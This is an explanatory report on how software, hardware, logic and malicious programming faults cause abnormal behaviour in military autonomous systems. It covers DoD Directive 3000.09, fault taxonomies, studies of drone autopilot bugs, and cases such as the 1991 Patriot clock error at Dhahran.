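# How software, hardware and logic faults make military autonomous systems behave abnormally

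## What it means for an autonomous system to fail

A military autonomous system is a machine or computer program that carries out part of a military task without a person directing each step. These systems include guns that shoot down incoming missiles, drones that steer themselves onto a target, unarmed vehicles that scout or carry supplies, and software that operates inside computer networks. People decide what the system is for and when to switch it on, and it then acts on the information it gathers. Occasionally it does something that its designers and operators neither intended nor expected. This is called abnormal behaviour, whatever the cause.

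An autonomous system may fail because a programmer wrote a line of code wrongly, a chip broke, its logic produced a bad conclusion from good data, or an enemy hid something in the software years earlier. Engineers describe all of these with the same few words, which need careful definition first because everyday English treats them as near-synonyms.

### Fault, error and failure

A fault is a defect or disturbance that can cause an error, which is a wrong internal state. A failure occurs when the system's behaviour departs from what it was meant to do. A fault can remain in a system for years without producing an error, and an error can disappear without reaching the output.

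Suppose a warship carries an automatic gun that fires on anything approaching fast, unless something blocks the shot. The crew can protect friendly aircraft by entering two compass bearings that define a no-fire sector. The software checks whether the target's bearing is at least the first number and at most the second, and holds fire if it is. This works for a sector from 20 to 60 degrees. But when a friendly aircraft is due back from the north, the crew enters a sector that runs from 350 degrees, through north, to 10 degrees. No number is both at least 350 and at most 10, so the check returns "outside the sector" for every bearing.

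The fault is the badly written check, which had been in the program from the start. It stayed dormant as long as crews happened to pick sectors that did not cross north. When the aircraft appears at 355 degrees, the program records that no protected sector lies in that direction. That false record is the error, and the failure occurs if the gun fires.

But the gun may well not fire. Most such weapons also use identification friend or foe (IFF), equipment that queries an aircraft electronically and treats a valid reply as proof that the aircraft is friendly. If the aircraft replies correctly, the IFF equipment blocks the shot, so the error has no effect and the crew may never learn of it.

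Some invented numbers show why faults like this survive. Say that crews enter a sector crossing north in one mission out of 50, that a friendly aircraft flies through such a sector in one out of 20 of those missions, and that the IFF check misses it in one out of 10 of those cases. The chance of a failure on any given mission is then

1/50 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 1/10,000.

A thousand trial missions would have less than a one in ten chance of showing the failure even once. The last fraction is also the least trustworthy, because it has to be the rate at which the IFF check misses friendly aircraft in these specific situations. That rate could be far higher than the equipment's average if, for example, the power problem that brought the aircraft home early had also disabled its transponder.

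Whether a problem counts as a fault, an error or a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Within the program, the sector check has failed as soon as it returns the wrong answer. For the gun as a whole, that wrong answer is only an error, and for the fleet that relies on the gun, a gun that shoots at friendly aircraft is a fault. Trouble spreads through a large system in this way, as the failure of one part becomes a fault in whatever depends on it.

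Some sources order these terms differently. In ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, the international standard vocabulary for systems and software engineering, one sense of "error" is a human action that produces an incorrect result, and a fault is the resulting defect in the software. The sequence then runs from error to fault to failure, and the "error" in the gun example would be the programmer's mistake in writing the code. Both usages are accepted, and a reader who doesn't notice the switch between documents will misread them. The rest of this report follows the first usage, in which the fault comes first and the error is a state of the machine.

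### The parts of an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon has to do several jobs roughly in sequence, and a fault can enter at any of them.

The first stage is sensing, in which radars, cameras and other instruments turn outside signals into measurements, and software combines the measurements into tracks of moving objects. A damaged antenna or a false signal from an enemy can make the system record an object in the wrong place or detect one that does not exist.

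The identification step labels each track as, for example, a missile, an airliner or a friendly aircraft. Misleading training examples or a dead transponder can cause it to mislabel a track that the sensors measured accurately.

The decision step compares the labelled tracks with the weapon's rules and goals, selects and ranks targets, and chooses when to fire. The faulty sector check is a failure of this step, and so would be a badly chosen goal that the software followed exactly as written.

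Action means aiming, releasing and steering the munition. A jammed fin or a corrupted command can send a correctly chosen shot somewhere else.

The weapon communicates with its operators throughout this process. Displays show them what it is doing, and a link carries their orders back. A fault in this communication can leave the crew looking at a picture several seconds old or prevent an order to stop from reaching the weapon.

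Each step treats the previous step's output as correct, so an error that enters early tends to look like ordinary data by the time it reaches the decision. The software that ranks targets, for example, receives a position, a speed and a label, with nothing to show that a faulty sensor produced them. As a result, where a weapon visibly misbehaves is a poor guide to where the fault lies.

### The definitions in Directive 3000.09

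International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The most convenient definition to borrow is from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), which defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after someone has switched it on, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that a person is watching and can override also counts, as long as it can go ahead without further input.

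The key word is "select". The department contrasts autonomous weapons with semi-autonomous ones, which are intended to engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has chosen. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, so a missile sent against it is semi-autonomous. A missile sent to look for any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific group.

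A semi-autonomous weapon may automate tracking and identifying possible targets, ranking the chosen ones, timing the shot and guiding the munition to its target. Faults can therefore enter it at nearly all the same points as in a weapon officially classed as autonomous. The classification also depends on intention. Under the directive, a homing missile counts as semi-autonomous when crews rely on tactics to make it likely that only the chosen target is in view when its seeker switches on. If a faulty seeker locks on to a fishing boat, the missile has in effect picked its own target, although it is still classed as semi-autonomous. The distinction between the two classes matters less for the study of failures than it does in law.

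The directive defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against a person or object that the commander or operator did not mean to attack. The department includes damage to bystanders and their property beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A weapon that destroys an enemy truck the commander had decided to spare has carried out an unintended engagement, even if the truck was a lawful target. The definition does not cover failures to fire, such as when a ship's weapon does not fire at a missile that then hits the ship.

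The directive defines failure broadly, to include any "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed", and lists many possible causes, from coding errors to enemy decoys. The "or" means the definition also covers a weapon that does exactly what its design calls for but not what anyone intended, which is what happens with most logic faults.

The directive does not apply to autonomous capabilities in cyberspace, so it does not cover a program that spreads through the wrong network. It also does not apply to unarmed platforms, even though an unarmed drone that reports a bus as a missile launcher can lead to a strike on the bus.

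The definitions above come from the 2023 text, which may soon be replaced. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original 2012 version, described the 2023 text in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* as the first major update since then. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to issue another update and ordered a review every year after that. No published replacement had been found by early December 2026, so the department may be late or may have finished a text that it has not released.

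Congress may also write much of the directive's approval process into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee included it in its draft of the annual defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also set up a repository of incidents covering system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Counting these together is sensible because a near miss is often an error that a safeguard caught in time, like the false record in the gun example.

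Analysts disagree about how much the definitions need to change. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating them rather than starting again. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls for a larger change. It argues that the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right, whichever drone or missile carries out the strike.

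### What is in service in 2026

The most familiar autonomous weapons are defensive. Warships carry guns such as the American Phalanx, which can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself, and armies use a land version against rockets and mortar shells. Some air-defence missile batteries have automatic modes, and some tanks carry launchers that intercept anti-tank rockets in flight. People cannot react fast enough to do these jobs by hand. Among offensive weapons, the Israeli Harpy circles over an area and dives on radars it detects. Homing missiles are common, and both sides in the war in Ukraine have used small drones that stay locked on a target a pilot has picked, so jamming the radio link no longer protects the target.

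These systems are hard to sort into official classes. *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*, from West Point's Lieber Institute, points out that many existing weapons fit more than one of the department's definitions, depending on the mode they are running in, and gives the example of the land-based gun used against rockets and mortars. After an accident, investigators often need to establish first which mode the crew had chosen, because the same gun with the same software may or may not have been waiting for a person's approval.

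The numbers are likely to grow. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported plans to put the American military's scattered drone programmes under a single headquarters, which is due to have a first operating capability by 1 October 2027.

### What does not count as abnormal

People often confuse abnormal behaviour with two other things, and both confusions make accident statistics hard to read.

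Poor performance within known limits is not abnormal behavior. If a seeker's maker says it picks the right object 95 times out of 100 in clear weather, one wrong pick in 20 shots is not abnormal, because the designers and operators expected misses at about that rate and accepted them. A wrong pick that hits somebody is still an unintended engagement. The Department of Defense takes the same view of risk. It asks for unintended engagements to be reduced to acceptable levels while the weapon still does its job, and it says this does not mean never engaging.

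In practice the border is hard to see from a few cases. A sound seeker would make three or more wrong picks in 20 shots about one time in thirteen, so three wrong picks are weak evidence that a seeker is broken. Five would be much stronger evidence, because a sound seeker would make five or more only about once in 400 such series. A single bad shot settles nothing unless investigators can trace it to a fault or show that the weapon was operating outside the conditions for which the 95 per cent held. The known limit covered only clear weather, so if nobody had foreseen what the seeker would do in fog, its behaviour there was abnormal even if every component worked.

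Failure is also confused with lawful use that people later regret. Suppose a commander orders a strike on a bridge, the weapon destroys it, and a week later the commander's own side needs the bridge to move supplies. The decision may deserve a great deal of criticism, but the weapon behaved as everyone intended and expected. Counting such cases as malfunctions makes the machines look worse than they are and understates the responsibility of the people who gave the order.

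Failures are harder to classify when a person chose the target based on what a machine reported. Suppose targeting software labels a school as a command post and an officer approves the strike. This is better read as an unintended engagement, because the officer meant to attack a command post, not a school. Calling it intended because the missile hit the building the officer selected would leave the software fault out of the record. It would also mean that an air-defence crew who approve a shot at a "missile" on their screen, and bring down a friendly jet, carried out an intended engagement, and hardly anyone would describe it that way. In both cases the weapon worked, and the system that supplied the label behaved abnormally.

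## How such failures are classified

An investigator could classify the case of the mislabelled school by what misled the software, by the wrong label or by the strike that followed. *Incorporating software failure in risk analysis*, by Thieme, Mosleh and colleagues, separates these into the cause, mode and effect of a failure. It lists 29 failure modes for software alone and notes that earlier lists often switched between whole programs, single functions and lines of code. Schemes that cover military systems have a similar problem, because they serve different purposes and classify different things.

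### Eight questions about a fault

The most detailed general scheme comes from computer engineering. In 2004, Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, sorted faults by what amounts to eight questions with two possible answers each:

- Phase: did the fault arise during development or during use?
- Boundary: did it start inside the system or outside it?
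- Origin: did nature cause it, or did people?
- Dimension: does it affect hardware or software?
- Objective: did someone mean to cause harm?
- Intent: did the person act deliberately or by mistake?
- Capability: was it an accident or the result of incompetence?
- Persistence: is it permanent, or does it pass by itself?

Eight two-way questions allow 2⁸ = 256 combinations, but the engineers found only 31 of them likely. Many of the others make no sense. For example, a fault caused by lightning can't be classed as deliberate or as the result of incompetence, because lightning has no objective.

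The faulty sector check in the warship's gun, which could not handle a sector running through north, was a development fault inside the system. It was a permanent, human-made software fault, introduced by mistake and without malice. Avizienis and colleagues would leave it to a board of inquiry or a court to decide whether the programmer made an accidental error or was unqualified for the job. By contrast, a bit flipped in the gun's memory by a cosmic ray is a natural, transient hardware fault that comes from outside the system during use.

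Objective refers to whether the person who caused a fault meant harm, and intent to whether they acted deliberately. An engineer who leaves out a safety check to make a program run faster has acted deliberately but without malice. People often recognise such a decision as a fault only after something has gone wrong.

The scheme also helps in analyzing enemy action. An outside fault usually needs a weakness inside the system to do harm. The engineers give the example of someone heating a computer's memory with a hairdryer to cause errors that let an intruder past its security. This is a malicious hardware fault from outside, and it works only because the memory and the software around it tolerate heat badly.

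The scheme's main drawback for autonomous weapons is that it divides faults only into hardware and software. It therefore groups a recognition model trained on the wrong pictures with a mistyped line of code, even though checking every line of the model's software might reveal no error. The vocabulary can also mislead, because Avizienis and colleagues use "malicious logic faults" for things such as viruses and Trojan horses. In this report, a logic fault is a fault in goals, rules, inference or learned judgement, and it need not involve malice.

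### Schemes written for policy

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 lists possible causes of failure without sorting them. They include human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, and equipment problems such as malfunctions, coding errors and degraded communications. About half the entries are enemy acts, including cyber-attacks, supply chain infiltration, jamming, decoys and spoofing (sending false signals that pass for real ones). The last entry is unanticipated battlefield situations.

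These entries overlap, since a coding error is a kind of malfunction and jamming is one way to degrade communications. The overlap matters little in a list of problems for designers to guard against, which the department says is incomplete. But it would confuse accident statistics, because two clerks could correctly file the same event under different entries.

The list has also barely changed since 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 directive repeats it from the earlier version, and the Federation of American Scientists quoted nearly identical wording from 2012. The department added requirements for AI elsewhere in the directive, but the list still has no entry for a learned model that misinterprets sensor data or for a badly chosen goal. Both would have to go under unanticipated situations, even if the designers could have anticipated them.

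*AI and International Security*, written by Puscas in 2023 for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), divides the risks of AI technology into safety, cybersecurity and human-machine interaction. Safety risks are unintended failures that come from how AI systems are built and trained. One is brittleness, which means that a system works well within narrow conditions and breaks down outside them. Cybersecurity risks are deliberate attacks on how a system learns or acts. Interaction risks arise when people trust a machine too much or too little, or otherwise misuse it, and they can lead to an accident even if the machine works as intended.

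Puscas's classification depends on whether anyone attacked the system, and on whether the problem was in the machine or in people's use of it. A cracked circuit board has no obvious place in this scheme, because Puscas classifies the risks of AI, not those of the vehicle that carries it.

In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Brookings Institution), Sisson treats technical failures as possible starting points for a crisis between states. She names three types: errors in an AI model that people can identify, errors in the model that they cannot identify, and unintentional distortion of signals by the natural world. Whether an error is identifiable depends on the investigators as much as on the model, so a better diagnostic tool could move an old case from the second type to the first. She also includes "malicious AI" among the unidentifiable errors, which leaves no obvious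 category for a planted fault that somebody has found. She lists deliberate interference by a government separately.

### Schemes built from records

Experts devised these schemes by reasoning about what could go wrong. Two research groups instead built their categories from records of actual failures.

*What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, by Thierauf and Scheutz, uses the dive reports of Sentry, an unarmed robot submarine that the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution operates for deep-sea research. After each dive, the crew writes a paragraph about what the robot was meant to do and what it did. The study covers dives 300 to 750, which total about 5,400 hours and more than 12,000 kilometres. Two language models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7, answered fixed questions about each report, such as whether a failure came from hardware, software, the environment or a human. The models agreed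 fully on 264 of 387 categorisations (68 per cent), and the researchers settled the other 123 by hand.

Of the 445 dives reviewed, 253 had no issues, 168 departed from the plan but finished the mission, and 24 ended early. So 43 per cent of dives had a failure event, but 95 per cent still achieved their main goals. The failure rate is high partly because it includes any departure from the plan, including changes that bad weather forced on the crew.

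Thierauf and Scheutz describe each failure by its cause, condition and effect. The condition covers whether the failure was constant or intermittent, and what the robot was doing before, during or after it. The effect is an aborted mission, a deviation from expected behaviour, or a gradual deterioration that has not yet changed the behaviour. Hardware failures were the most common on the research submarine Sentry, but no single cause accounted for a majority. The paper gives no count for each cause, so readers cannot use its figures to compare Sentry with another fleet. The scheme does not include sabotage because a research submarine has no enemy.

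Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, studied AI agents, programs in which a language model plans steps and calls other software to carry them out. They collected 13,602 bug reports and code fixes from 40 public software projects and sampled 385 of them, with each type of project represented in proportion. Two of the researchers read the sample in batches of 25, labelled each fault, and grouped the labels into 34 types in 14 categories.

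The categories fall under four parts of an agent. The largest group, with 155 faults, was in the surrounding infrastructure, such as incompatible software libraries and poor error handling. Reasoning and control accounted for 86, context and memory for 67, and the use of tools and outside services for 62. These figures add up to 370, not 385, so shares calculated from them are approximate, but ordinary software problems clearly made up much of the total. Many of the reasoning and control faults were also mundane, such as a wrong setting for the language model or a change in its supplier's interface.

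The team's findings leave out operator error and the most elusive faults, because it kept only closed reports and accepted fixes and filtered out user mistakes and problems that nobody could reproduce. In a survey of 145 developers, 84 per cent said the scheme covered the faults they had met, though some wanted more detail on failures of meaning and on coordination between agents.

### Four classes of fault

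It makes sense to classify faults in military autonomous systems by the remedy they call for. This gives four classes: software, hardware, logic and malicious programming.

The oldest distinction is between hardware and software failures, and both the eight-question scheme and the Sentry scheme include it. As Thieme and colleagues explain, software fails mainly because of mistakes in design and coding, and its failure rate does not depend on age. A new part fixes a fault caused by wear, but a fresh copy of a faulty program contains the same mistake. Every other weapon running that program has the mistake too.

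A logic fault makes a system act wrongly even though its code and hardware work as built. Such faults need their own class because, as Thieme and colleagues also observe, software can correctly carry out its programmed actions in a situation where those actions are unsafe. This class includes badly specified goals and the brittleness that Puscas describes. It probably also includes the failures of meaning that some developers in Shah and colleagues' study wanted to add.

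Malicious programming covers any fault that someone has deliberately put into software, a learned model, data or a chip to use later. Intent defines this class, regardless of which part of the system contains the fault. Ordinary testing relies on the assumption that nobody is trying to hide the fault, but a saboteur can choose a trigger (the input or condition that activates the fault) that testers are unlikely to try.

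Enemy acts during a mission can be classified by the weakness they exploit, so they do not need a fifth class. An outside fault usually needs an inside one to cause harm. Jamming that drowns out a receiver is a hardware disturbance, a decoy that fools a recognition model exploits a logic fault, and an intruder who gets in through a missing check in the code exploits a software fault.

| Class | Typical cause | Persistence | Outward sign | Can testers reproduce it? |
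|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Mistake in code or design; mismatch between programs | Permanent until someone fixes it, but often dormant | Crash, freeze, late or wrong output | Yes, if they can recreate the inputs, timing and internal state |
| Hardware | Wear, manufacturing defect, heat, radiation, jamming | Permanent for a broken part, transient for a flipped bit | Dead or erratic part; implausible readings | Usually for a broken part, rarely for a passing disturbance |
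| Logic | Badly chosen goal or rule; training that does not match the field | Permanent until someone changes the goal, the rule or the training | Smooth operation towards the wrong result, often without a warning | Often, if they can recreate the scene closely enough |
| Malicious programming | Someone hid a fault on purpose | Permanent, but dormant until the trigger appears | Nothing before the trigger; afterwards it can resemble any other class | Yes with the trigger, very unlikely without it |

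Thieme and colleagues write that a software failure will always recur under the same circumstances. Avizienis and colleagues write that most of the faults left in large, complex software are elusive, meaning that nobody can reliably trigger them again. Both claims can be true, because the "same circumstances" include the exact state of the program and the exact timing of every request. Testers who know only where the weapon was and what it fired at don't have enough information to recreate those circumstances.

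Each type of fault tends to produce certain outward signs, but those signs do not prove which type occurred. A cracked sensor and a poorly trained model can both lead the system to assign a wrong label with high confidence, and the operator may see no warning in either case.

### One event under three schemes

Suppose a weapon is circling in search of rocket launchers when the heat of the day disturbs its thermal camera, and a bright band appears along one edge of every image. Engineers never trained the recognition model on such images. The model labels a lorry carrying irrigation pipes as a rocket launcher, and the weapon destroys the lorry. The code has run as written, and nobody has tampered with it.

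Under the eight questions, this failure involves two faults. The heat is a natural, transient hardware fault that reached the camera from outside during use. The gap in the training is a permanent, human-made software fault from development, and this weakness allowed the heat to do harm. If the engineers knew about the bright band and skipped the extra training to meet a deadline, the gap was also deliberate, though not malicious.

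Under UNIDIR's division, the case is a single safety risk. The model was brittle, and the hot camera was just one of the conditions it could not handle. No attacker or operator misuse was involved.

How investigators classify this failure under Sisson's types depends on what evidence survives. If the weapon sent its images back before it struck, they can see the bright band and classify the failure as signal distortion. They could just as well remove the band, see the label change, and classify it as an identifiable error in the model. If the images burned with the weapon, they won't know about the band and will classify the same failure as an unidentifiable error.

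These differences would affect which repairs people made. An engineer reading the first analysis would shield the camera and retrain the model. Someone who had only the UNIDIR category might retrain the model but leave the camera unshielded, and a file marked "unidentifiable" would give nobody a reason to change either. Under the four classes, the record would list a hardware fault and a logic fault, with a note on how they combined.

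### Overlap, human error and unknown causes

The lorry case falls into two classes. Avizienis and colleagues note that system failures often turn out, on later examination, to involve several faults that existed together. The four classes can accommodate such cases because they apply to faults rather than to accidents, so one accident can count under several. The shares in a table of accidents may therefore add up to more than 100 per cent.

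A single fault that fits two classes is harder to classify. If the gun's specification required protection for any sector the crew entered, the faulty check was a software fault, because the code did not do what the design called for. If the specification called for comparing the bearing with two numbers, the code correctly implemented a bad rule, and the fault was a logic fault. An investigator would have to find the original specification to decide between them.

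The Sentry records include a fault that is similarly hard to classify. On one dive, a methane sensor attached to the robot's recovery hook caused lopsided drag, and the robot steered badly above 0.6 metres per second. One could blame the hardware, the people who mounted the sensor there, or control software that could not compensate. The crew did not need to choose among these explanations, and planned to keep later surveys at or below that speed.

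How much this matters depends partly on how clear the sorting rules are. When two of Shah and colleagues' annotators first judged which projects belonged in their study, their agreement scored 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After they rewrote the criteria, it rose to 0.83. The two language models in the Sentry study agreed 68 per cent of the time for a related reason, as they sometimes differed on whether a dive with a corrected problem was a failure. Small differences between classes in any such count deserve little weight unless the researchers publish their rules and their rate of agreement.

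Human error occurs in all four classes because people write the code, assemble the boards, choose the goals and plant the backdoors, so a fifth class for it would include most of the others. The share of failures attributed to human error also depends on how far an inquiry goes. *Dependability and its Threats* (Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, 2004) gives rough figures for non-malicious failures. In computer systems such as transaction servers, people's interaction with the system accounted for about 20 per cent and development faults for about 60 per cent. In larger controlled systems such as airliners and telephone networks, interaction accounted for 40 to 50 per cent and development faults for 15 to 20 per cent. The paper adds that deeper analysis often traces interaction failures back to development faults, as when a pilot presses the wrong button on what may be a badly designed panel.

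Blame is also hard to measure. Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, classify the human role in a failure as accidental, negligent, intentional or malicious. They call a failure negligent if people could have foreseen it but did not. Using these categories, they rated a fatal Uber crash as negligent and a fatal Tesla crash as accidental, but they admit that such ratings are partly subjective. Recording who erred, and when, alongside the class of the fault is better than making human error a separate class.

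The four classes do not cover every unintended engagement. If an officer enters the wrong coordinates and a weapon that is working correctly strikes them, none of the classes applies. Puscas has a heading for such cases under human-machine interaction. Counts based on the four classes will therefore understate how often weapons hit something their users did not mean to attack.

Failures with unknown causes are a bigger problem for classification. Avizienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, so the class of a fault in their scheme is a judgement. Thierauf and Scheutz had a robot that usually returned and a crew that recorded what happened, but they still found that working out causes generally requires access to the system while it runs. Causes are harder to determine when a weapon explodes on its target, because the explosion destroys much of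 the evidence.

A fault's symptoms can help identify its cause, but they help less when the symptom is strange behaviour, which is where an inquiry into an autonomous weapon would start. Among the faults that Shah and colleagues studied, 26 of the 28 failures to install a software component came from changes in other people's software, so an engineer who saw that symptom could guess the cause with some confidence. Of the 24 cases in which an agent behaved strangely, only 12 shared the most common cause, which was trouble keeping track of the agent's own state. These numbers are small, and the programs were not weapons.

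Malice is the hardest cause to establish, because a planted flaw and an honest mistake can be the same line of code. Only evidence about the person who wrote it can distinguish them. A count of malicious faults will therefore miss any that were taken for mistakes, and a suspicious government may wrongly classify some mistakes as malicious.

Investigators can manage this problem if they state how confident they are in each classification, allow "undetermined" as an answer, and reopen old cases when new evidence arrives. Sun Chenghao, in a reply published alongside Sisson's article, proposes regular reports of cases in which a system's decisions diverge significantly from what people expected, including those nobody can explain. A single case of a destroyed lorry with no surviving images would stay undetermined, but several such cases in the same summer, all on hot afternoons, would give engineers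 a reason to test the camera.

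## Software faults

Software can fail when the situations it has to handle change, even though it does not wear out. A program with a dormant mistake can run well for 20 years and then fail within weeks when people start using it differently.

Armed forces seldom publish their weapons' code or the bugs they find in it, so much of the best evidence comes from PX4 and ArduPilot, two open-source autopilot programs for drones. Anyone can read their code, bug reports and fixes.

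### The main forms

The simplest software fault is a wrong computation. ArduPilot has a command that moves a servo, a small motor that positions a part, back and forth a set number of times. *Mission (Im)Possible* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the command accepts a negative number of repeats and can turn it into a very large positive one. This can happen when code reads the stored bits of a negative number as if they represented a positive number. In 16 bits, for example, minus one becomes 65,535. The servo then keeps moving almost indefinitely instead of stopping after a few cycles.

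Other faults depend on timing. In PX4, one module handles the operator's commands and another steers towards the next waypoint, a point on the planned route. When the operator pauses a mission, the first module records the pause, but depending on the timing, the second may keep using the old waypoint. The display then shows that the drone is holding its position while the drone flies on, perhaps towards an obstacle the operator was trying to avoid.

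Software can fail when steps run in the wrong order, even if the steps look unrelated. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *An Exploratory Study of Autopilot Software Bugs in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, describe PX4 code that converted a sensor's pressure reading before its temperature reading. The two lines shared no variables, but the pressure conversion needed a result from the temperature conversion. Nobody could have found the fault from those lines alone, and a developer found it while working through the sensor's data sheet.

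A program can also take a sensible action in the wrong state. ArduPilot had a routine to shut down an aircraft after a crash, which ran whenever the GPS speed fell below the aircraft's stall speed. But a failed GPS receiver reports a speed of zero. Taylor, Boubin and colleagues explain in *A Study on Software Bugs in Unmanned Aircraft Systems* that losing GPS in flight therefore made the software disarm a healthy aircraft, which then crashed. The developers fixed this by adding one condition to check that the GPS is working before the software uses its speed.

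Mismatched interfaces arise when two parts of a system interpret the same number differently. ArduPilot's message handler once passed altitudes above sea level to a navigation system that measured altitude from the launch point. A drone that took off from a field 300 metres above sea level and received an order to fly at 350 metres above sea level would have climbed 350 metres instead of 50. Such mistakes are easy to make because the message protocol that both autopilots use has 21 coordinate frames, and some of its messages use metres while others use centimetres.

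Finally, software may fail to detect a problem or recover from it. ArduPilot's Brake mode stops a drone by setting its target speed to zero. *RouthSearch* (2025) describes a drone that circled endlessly because badly chosen control settings kept it from reaching that target. PX4 has a recovery rule that pushes a drone back out of a no-fly zone. In a narrow corridor between two such zones, the rule can push the drone back and forth between them until a person takes over. This case is close to a logic fault because the code may follow the rule correctly, but the rule does not suit the place. Liang and colleagues call all their findings "logic flaws", but most are software faults because the code does not do what its design calls for.

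### The Patriot clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery protecting the air base there never engaged the Scud. The main public account of why it failed to do so is *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress.

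After a Patriot's radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be when the radar next looks for it. It then processes only the radar returns from the range gate, a window around that predicted position. If an object appears inside the window, the computer treats it as a Scud and continues tracking it. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time since the last detection, so an error in the time moves the window.

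The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To get seconds, the computer multiplied the count by 0.1, which has no exact form in binary. It runs on for ever as 0.000110011001100..., much as one third does in decimal, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. The computer scientist Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out what this does. Cutting the number off after 23 binary places gives

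0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰),

which is too small by about one part in a million. Every tick of the clock therefore lost about 0.000000095 seconds. A hundred hours contain 3,600,000 ticks, and the loss over that time comes to 0.3433 seconds.

| Hours running | Clock ticks | Time error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 288,000 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 720,000 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 3,600,000 | 0.3433 | 687 |

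The times and shifts in the table are GAO's, and the shifts correspond to a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. GAO's text gives a Scud's speed as about 3,750 miles per hour (about 1,700 metres per second), which would make the last shift about 575 metres. The difference does not affect the outcome. Project officials told GAO that a Patriot could not track a Scud once the window had shifted by 50 per cent, which happened after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours, so it was searching for the missile in the wrong part of the sky.

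Skeel noticed that this account is puzzling, because tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, not on the time since the computer was switched on. If the recorded times of both pulses are too small by one part in a million, the interval between them is too small by the same proportion. For pulses a second apart, the error would be a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels about two millimetres.

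According to Skeel, the rounding errors mattered because they had stopped cancelling out. When the Patriot went to the Gulf, engineers changed its 20-year-old software to cope with fast ballistic missiles, and one change added a more accurate routine for converting clock time. The program needed the routine in about half a dozen places, but the engineers did not insert it in all of them. The program then subtracted a truncated time from an accurate one, which left the whole accumulated error in the result. Skeel gives no source for this beyond "further inquiries", but it explains why such a small rounding error mattered, which GAO's account does not. It also means that the truncation had been harmless for most of its life, until engineers replaced it in only some of the places where it was used.

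On 11 February, two weeks before the failure, the Patriot project office received Israeli data that showed a 20 per cent shift after eight hours of running. Officials assumed that other users did not run their systems for that long, and they did not calculate when the shift would make a Patriot useless. They released a correction on 16 February. On 21 February they sent a message that "very long run times" could cause trouble, but did not say how long that was. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds.

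According to GAO, the corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) cites Army documents that put the software tape in Saudi Arabia on 24 February. Both dates can be right if the tape then took two days to reach Dhahran.

The Israeli data came from recorders that Israeli commanders attached to their Patriots. American commanders also had portable recorders but chose not to use them because they feared the recorders would shut the system down.

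The clock fault kept the battery from trying to intercept the Scud, but a correct clock might not have saved the barracks. Skeel notes that there were serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### The F-22s at the date line

On 11 February 2007, twelve American F-22 fighters had to turn back while flying from Hawaii to Japan on the type's first overseas deployment. *Raptors arrive at Kadena* (Johnson, 2007), the Air Force's account, mentions only a software issue that affected the navigation system. *Raptor's Roost* (Government Executive, 2007) reported that the pilots tried unsuccessfully to reboot and that tanker aircraft escorted them back to Hawaii. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had a patch ready within 48 hours, according to Time.

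A retired general told CNN, in a transcript that Defense Industry Daily reproduced, that the F-22s' systems failed at the international date line. The Air Force declined to discuss this claim with FlightGlobal. If the general was right, the fault may have resembled the warship's sector check that could not handle north. Longitude jumps from 180 degrees west to 180 degrees east at the date line, and code that expects it to change smoothly can produce nonsensical results. That would also explain why rebooting didn't help. A restart clears an error that has built up over time, as in the Patriot, but the aircraft would still have been near the date line. The F-22 pilots could follow a tanker home, which an unmanned aircraft might not have been able to do.

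### What studies of bugs have found

Taylor and colleagues studied 277 bugs that users and developers of ArduPilot and PX4 reported between 2016 and 2020. They sorted the bugs by cause and counted how many led to a crash or to a fly-away, in which the pilot loses control of the drone.

| Cause | Bugs | Crash or fly-away |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic (code that runs properly but does the wrong thing) | 183 | 24 |
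| Mishandled sensor readings | 63 | 23 |
| Illegal use of memory | 13 | 11 |
| Concurrency (clashes between tasks running at once) | 3 | 1 |
| Other | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 277 | 59 |

Semantic bugs made up 66 per cent of all bugs, but only about one in eight of them was dangerous. Sensor bugs were much rarer but caused almost as many crashes and fly-aways. Memory bugs were rarer still, and nearly all of them were dangerous because a program that crashes in flight may bring down the aircraft.

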